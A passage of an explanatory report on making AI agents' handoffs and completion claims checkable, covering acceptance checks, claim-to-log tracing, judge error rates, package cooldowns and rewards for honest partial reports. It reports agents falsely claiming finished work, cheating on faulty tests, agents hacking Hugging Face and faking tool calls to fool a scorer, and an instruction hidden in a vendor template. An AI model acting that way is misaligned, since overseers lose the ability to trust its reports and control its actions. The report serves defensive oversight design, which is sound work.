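A fuller handoff record takes up space in the next agent's context, which can make its work less reliable. The illustrative figures that Anchan and Sen used for their ledger give an idea of the trade-off. There, each extra token added 0.000005 to the log-loss of every transaction. If a fuller record adds 300 tokens and each agent handles five transactions, the extra log-loss per agent is

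300 × 0.000005 × 5 = 0.0075

Each handoff in that example had a log-loss of 0.02, so the fuller record would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 37.5% of that loss. A company might accept a smaller reduction to protect a file that it can't recall after sending.

Checks also take time. In the Argentine trial, handing over each patient took 7.29 minutes with I-PASS and 5.96 minutes without it, although the handoff for the whole shift took no longer. In the vendor example, waiting for the security team causes the greater delay, and the employee may miss the deadline. The planner could reduce that risk by requesting the review as soon as the employee asks for the summary, rather than when the summary is ready to send.

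People and agents can also fill in forms without thinking. The records from the Copenhagen operating theatres, for example, listed many checks that the cameras didn't show. An agent could likewise write "nothing" under "not done" without checking. Requiring an entry in every field may also encourage agents to make one up, as some did when a tool required a key they didn't have.

The harness can fill in some fields from its own logs, such as which files an agent opened and when it last checked the approval register. The form should accept "unknown" for the others. A company could also require the full record only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, since filling in seven fields to correct a spelling mistake wastes time and tokens.

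### When to remove a handoff

Removing a handoff is sometimes better than trying to make it safer. A short task may end before the benefit of a fresh context makes up for the information lost in the handoff, as in the ledger calculations. A handoff is also hard to justify if the receiver brings no new information, tools or authority, or needs so much background that only the full record would be enough.

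In the vendor example, the planner adds nothing to the reviewer's finding that approval is missing. The reviewer could record that finding directly in the approval register, which the sending software checks. The planner would still schedule the task but could no longer reword the blocker.

The company could go further and give the whole task to one agent, which would see both the policy and the reviewer's finding in full. But that agent would also read material from outside the company and have permission to send files. An attacker who hid an instruction in the vendor's template would then need to fool only one agent. The same agent would also be responsible for both meeting the deadline and deciding whether the summary was safe to share.

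Asking the security team for approval is a handoff worth keeping, even though removing it would be the quickest way to meet the deadline. The security team has authority that none of the agents have, and its members can check the summary for customer names themselves.

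## How to make completion safer

An agent can report that a job is finished even when it isn't. Confirming that a customer was refunded, for example, requires checking the payments database. Completion is therefore safer if the agent can only request the "done" status, and software sets it after checking the state of the system.

### Acceptance checks for the vendor example

An acceptance check is a test that work must pass before it counts as complete. Someone should write these checks before the work starts, because an agent that writes them afterwards can choose tests its work already passes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar rule for any claim about an agent. Before judging the claim, people must settle which policy applies, what the claim covers, which records would decide it, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict from them.

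The employee wants the redacted summary to reach the vendor by 5 p.m. on Friday, if policy allows. That request could become five checks (the details are invented):

| Requirement | Check | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security approved this version | A current approval exists for version 9c7 | Approval register | Before sending |
| The summary names no customers | No name in the customer database appears in the file | The file and the database | Before sending |
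| Only the vendor receives it | The only recipient is the address in the contract | Outgoing message and contract | Before sending |
| The vendor got the approved version | The attachment's fingerprint is 9c7 | Mail server's log | After sending |
| It arrived on time | The vendor's server accepted it by 5 p.m. on Friday | Mail server's log | After sending |

In the original run, the first check would have failed, so the software would have blocked the file and left the ticket open. The first three checks have to run before the file goes out because nobody can recall it afterwards.

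A check can also be inconclusive. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated violation contradicts a claim that an agent always follows a policy, even if other records are missing. Without such a violation, missing evidence leaves the claim undecided. So if the mail server's log is unavailable on Friday evening, the ticket should read "unknown" until someone can check the log.

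These checks cover only what somebody thought to write down. The name search would pass a summary that described a customer as "the largest hospital in the region". An agent can also pass a check without doing the work, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did when they cheated on a faulty test. Hiding some checks from the agent makes this harder.

### Linking each claim to the record of the work

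Final reports also contain statements about the agent's own work, such as "I compared the summary with the original". A reviewer can't check that statement against the approval register or the mail server, but may be able to check it against a log of the agent's actions.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that links the claims in a coding agent's report to the evidence behind them. It works in three steps:

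1. Software copies the transcript of the session and sorts it into records of messages, commands and results, without interpreting them.
2. A model groups these records into pieces of work, and the pieces into phases such as inspection and validation.
3. The model adds labelled links. For example, a command "produces" a file, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim.

When an agent's claims link to the original records, a reviewer can start from a claim and trace it back to the evidence. In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library, and reported one passing test run in its final status. The record showed that the agent first tested ordinary routes, and only later looked at how the library handles missing points, fixed its function and tested the fix. The reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

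Applied to an invented report from the vendor example, the method might give these results:

| Statement in the report | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I sent version 9c7" | A send command with 9c7 attached, and the server's confirmation | Supported |
| "I compared it with the original" | No command that opened the original | Contradicted, if the log is complete |
| "Security is happy with it" | A message from the planner, but nothing from security | Unsupported |
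| "It contains no customer names" | A command that displayed the whole file | Undecided |

The method is best at catching claims about actions that never happened, such as a claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one. It can't catch a mistaken judgment about a file the agent did read. It also misses omissions, because a report that never mentions the unread files contains no claim to check. Catching omissions requires a list of the work the agent was supposed to do.

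Opening a file is also weak evidence that an agent read it properly. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions but don't measure how often its links are wrong. They warn that the model's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so the tool keeps the original records visible.

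*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) reports error rates for a related method, tested on claims from three fact-checking collections rather than on agents' reports. The method flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims (88.5%) that the evidence contradicted or didn't clearly support, but it also flagged 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%). If errors were independent, a report with ten supported claims would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

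### Evidence that the worker did not select

A log is less useful if the agent writes it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) restates an earlier result that a record written only by the audited party can't establish that nothing was left out. Signing the log helps reveal later changes, but it can't supply an entry the agent never made. The mail server's log is better evidence because it lists the messages that passed through it, whether or not the agent mentioned them.

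The harness should write the log somewhere the agent can't edit, because agents may falsify records they expect someone to read. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's review of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

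Stored approvals also have limits. According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), a fingerprint and an outside timestamp can support the claim that an approval record is unchanged and existed by a certain time. The paper recommends stating with each such claim what it does not establish. For the vendor file, that would include whether the person in the security team opened it.

A second model adds little if it reads only the final report. It might notice a contradiction within the report, but it needs access to the register to tell whether an approval was given.

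The checker also has to use the evidence it gets, and agents usually didn't in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Advani gave three model judges the sequences of calls that agents had made to everyday apps in AppWorld and asked them to tell false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. Guessing would score 0.5. In one set of instructions, Advani pointed out that a run that only reads data can't complete a task that requires a change. These instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.27. A simple classifier trained on such sequences scored 0.95.

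These judges are well behind current models, and GPT-6 Astra did much better with coding records and a list of typical errors. But ordinary software can determine whether a run changed anything, so there is little reason to have a model judge that.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents report 1,000 tasks as complete and 100 of these reports are false. A model judge catches 60% of the false reports and wrongly flags 20% of the good work. A check on the system's state catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%.

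| | Model judge | State check |
|---|---|---|
| False successes caught | 60 | 95 |
| False successes missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 180 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 91% |

If a person needs ten minutes to examine each flagged task, the judge's flags take 40 hours to review and the state check's take about 17. The state check catches more failures with less than half the human effort. The judge is still better than random selection, which would find only about 24 false successes in 240 tasks.

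Adding a second judge with the same error rates has limited benefit. If the two judges make independent errors and human reviewers check every task that either one flags, the reviewers catch 84 false successes but also have to review 324 false alarms. If they check only tasks that both judges flag, they catch 36 false successes and review 36 false alarms. Two judges with the same evidence and blind spots would flag the same tasks, so the second would change nothing.

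The balance also depends on how often the agents fail. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were false, the same state check would catch nine or ten of them and raise about ten false alarms, so roughly half of its flags would be wrong.

### Work that has no state to check

Many tasks leave no database record that shows whether the agent did them well. For example, there is no record of whether a contract summary missed an unusual clause, whether a research report represents its sources fairly, or whether an agent thought carefully about the 240 proofs it opened. Software can confirm that the report exists and that its quotations match the sources, which leaves people more time for the questions that require judgment.

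A company can estimate how much a reviewing agent misses by planting faults, as researchers do in experiments. For example, it could add ten invented customer names to test copies of vendor files and count how many the agent finds. If the agent finds only eight, it probably misses real names too, though planted names may be easier or harder to spot.

Sometimes the person who receives the work can check it, which may be why false success was rare in Advani's telecom conversations.

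### Moving the last step before the goal

People who forget a last step usually know about it, so more instruction may not help. The bank card, Byrne and Bovair's example, is easier to remember if the machine returns it before releasing the cash. The customer still wants the money, so taking the card becomes a step towards the goal.

Li, Blandford and colleagues describe how Byrne and Davis tested this idea with the computer game in which players had to switch off a tracking device after destroying a ship. In a redesigned version, players had to switch it off before they could complete the task, and the error disappeared. Reminders can also work, but in tests with the same game, only a cue just before the last step reliably prevented the error.

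In the vendor example, the employee might forget to log the approval number after the file has gone out. The company could make the number a required field in the form that sends the file. A prompt when the employee clicks "close ticket" would be a weaker fix. A reminder in the morning's instructions would probably do little, because it comes too early.

Some steps can't come first. For example, a track crew can't return a railway switch to its normal position until it has finished working on the line. The supervisor can instead count the job as finished only once the switch is back. For agents, the harness can often do the last step itself, such as deleting temporary files and cancelling credentials whenever a run ends. This works even if the agent would have forgotten the step or falsely reported doing it.

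### Waiting before installing new releases

A company that installs a software update accepts someone else's work as complete. A waiting period before installation gives others time to discover whether the release is malicious.

Such discoveries often come quickly. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed from attacks with stolen credentials stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The table shows how many of these releases a strict wait would have kept out, and how soon public warnings appeared for the 4,229 malicious npm versions in the larger census.

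| Wait | Reconstructed releases kept out | Census versions with a warning by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 | 90% |

The census results are less encouraging. The reconstructed attacks are well documented, and people may have noticed them sooner than most. But a warning can appear after the registry has removed the release, so the census may understate how much waiting would help.

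Waiting also works well with the pnpm rule against weaker evidence of origin. Attackers can often get around that rule, but it flagged all five releases that a one-day wait would have let through.

Software companies have started to delay updates by default. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security updates are exempt, since delaying them would leave known weaknesses open. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and other npm packages with over two billion combined weekly downloads. The malicious versions were online for about two hours, long enough for an automated tool to propose them to a project.

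Few projects set a waiting period when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot had turned on the cooldown feature in its first ten months. The most common delay was seven days.

By default, recent versions of pnpm wait until a release is one day old before installing it, but they make an exception if no older release meets the project's requirements. Setting the wait explicitly removes this exception. A person or agent can also bypass a project's settings by installing a package outside the project, so a company that relies on waiting should enforce it for the whole computer.

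As GitHub acknowledges, waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system. Still, *package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts William Woodruff's argument that a seven-day wait would have prevented most of the harm from ten past attacks, because eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) raises the deeper objection that these figures come from a time when most people installed releases immediately, and that nobody knows whether they would hold if everyone waited.

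*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* adds the moral objection that those who wait rely on others to get hacked first. The essay proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine it, and maintainers would learn of any release they hadn't authorised. Debian, a Linux system, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version.

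Both objections depend on who discovers the attacks. Waiting would still work if automated scanners find most attacks, because scanners can examine a release that nobody has installed. If victims find most of them, having everyone wait would mainly delay discovery. The detection times don't show whether scanners or victims found the attacks. Holding releases at the registry would at least protect everyone equally, though it would need a fast route for urgent security fixes.

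### Making an honest partial report acceptable

An agent that has read 200 of 240 proofs has done useful work. If it can only report "done" or "failed", it has to either overstate that work or have it counted as worthless. A third status, "partly done", should list what the agent finished, what remains and why it stopped, so another worker can continue.

In the vendor example, the right report on Friday might be: "I have not sent it because security has not approved version 9c7. I requested approval on Thursday at 10:50." The employee's request remains unfulfilled, but the agent has done everything it was allowed to do. If a company counts such reports as failures, whoever adjusts the agent has a reason to make it less careful.

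The same problem can arise in training if graders score honest partial reports below false claims of complete work. Suppose (the scores are invented) that a report of complete work earns 10 points, an honest partial report earns 6, and a false claim earns 10 if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it. If the grader catches false claims with probability *c*, honesty pays better when

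6 > 10 × (1 − *c*)

which means that *c* has to exceed 40%. If an honest partial report earns only 2 points, the grader has to catch more than 80% of false claims. With a check that catches 95%, even 1 point is enough.

However, the reward for partial reports should be low enough that finishing is still worth the extra effort, or agents will learn to stop early. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar problem in their experiments, where too large a reward for reporting bugs led models to call correct programs buggy.

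Rewarding admissions didn't solve the problem at OpenAI, so other features of the grader probably matter too. Smyth and colleagues point to whether the grader sees the record of the work or only the report, and whether it gives the whole run a single score or scores individual steps separately. A single score can reward a false sentence along with the good work around it, even if the grader had the evidence to catch the falsehood.

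### Where to use human review

People can examine only a small share of what agents produce, and they can become complacent if asked to approve everything. Their review is most useful before irreversible actions and on work that software can't check.

For the rest, software can rank the tasks by how suspicious they look. Advani's word-based classifier gives an idea of the returns:

| Conversations people review | False successes found | Share of reviewed conversations that were false successes |
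|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 51% | 72% |
| Top 10% | 72% | 50% |
| Top 20% | 89% | 31% |

In simulated customer service, reviewing the first 5% of conversations found half of the false successes, while extending the review from 10% to 20% found only another 17%. A classifier moved to a new kind of work needs fresh examples, and 50 to 100 of each type restored most of its accuracy in Advani's tests.

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of unflagged tasks, because otherwise nobody will learn what the checks miss. But a small sample can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers examine 100 accepted tasks and find no false successes, the true rate could still be about 3%.

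Reviewers need the evidence as well as the agent's message, with any failed or undecided checks at the top. In the vendor example, the software can confirm the recipient, the version and the approval. The reviewer should spend their time reading the summary before it goes out, looking for details that would identify a customer who isn't named.
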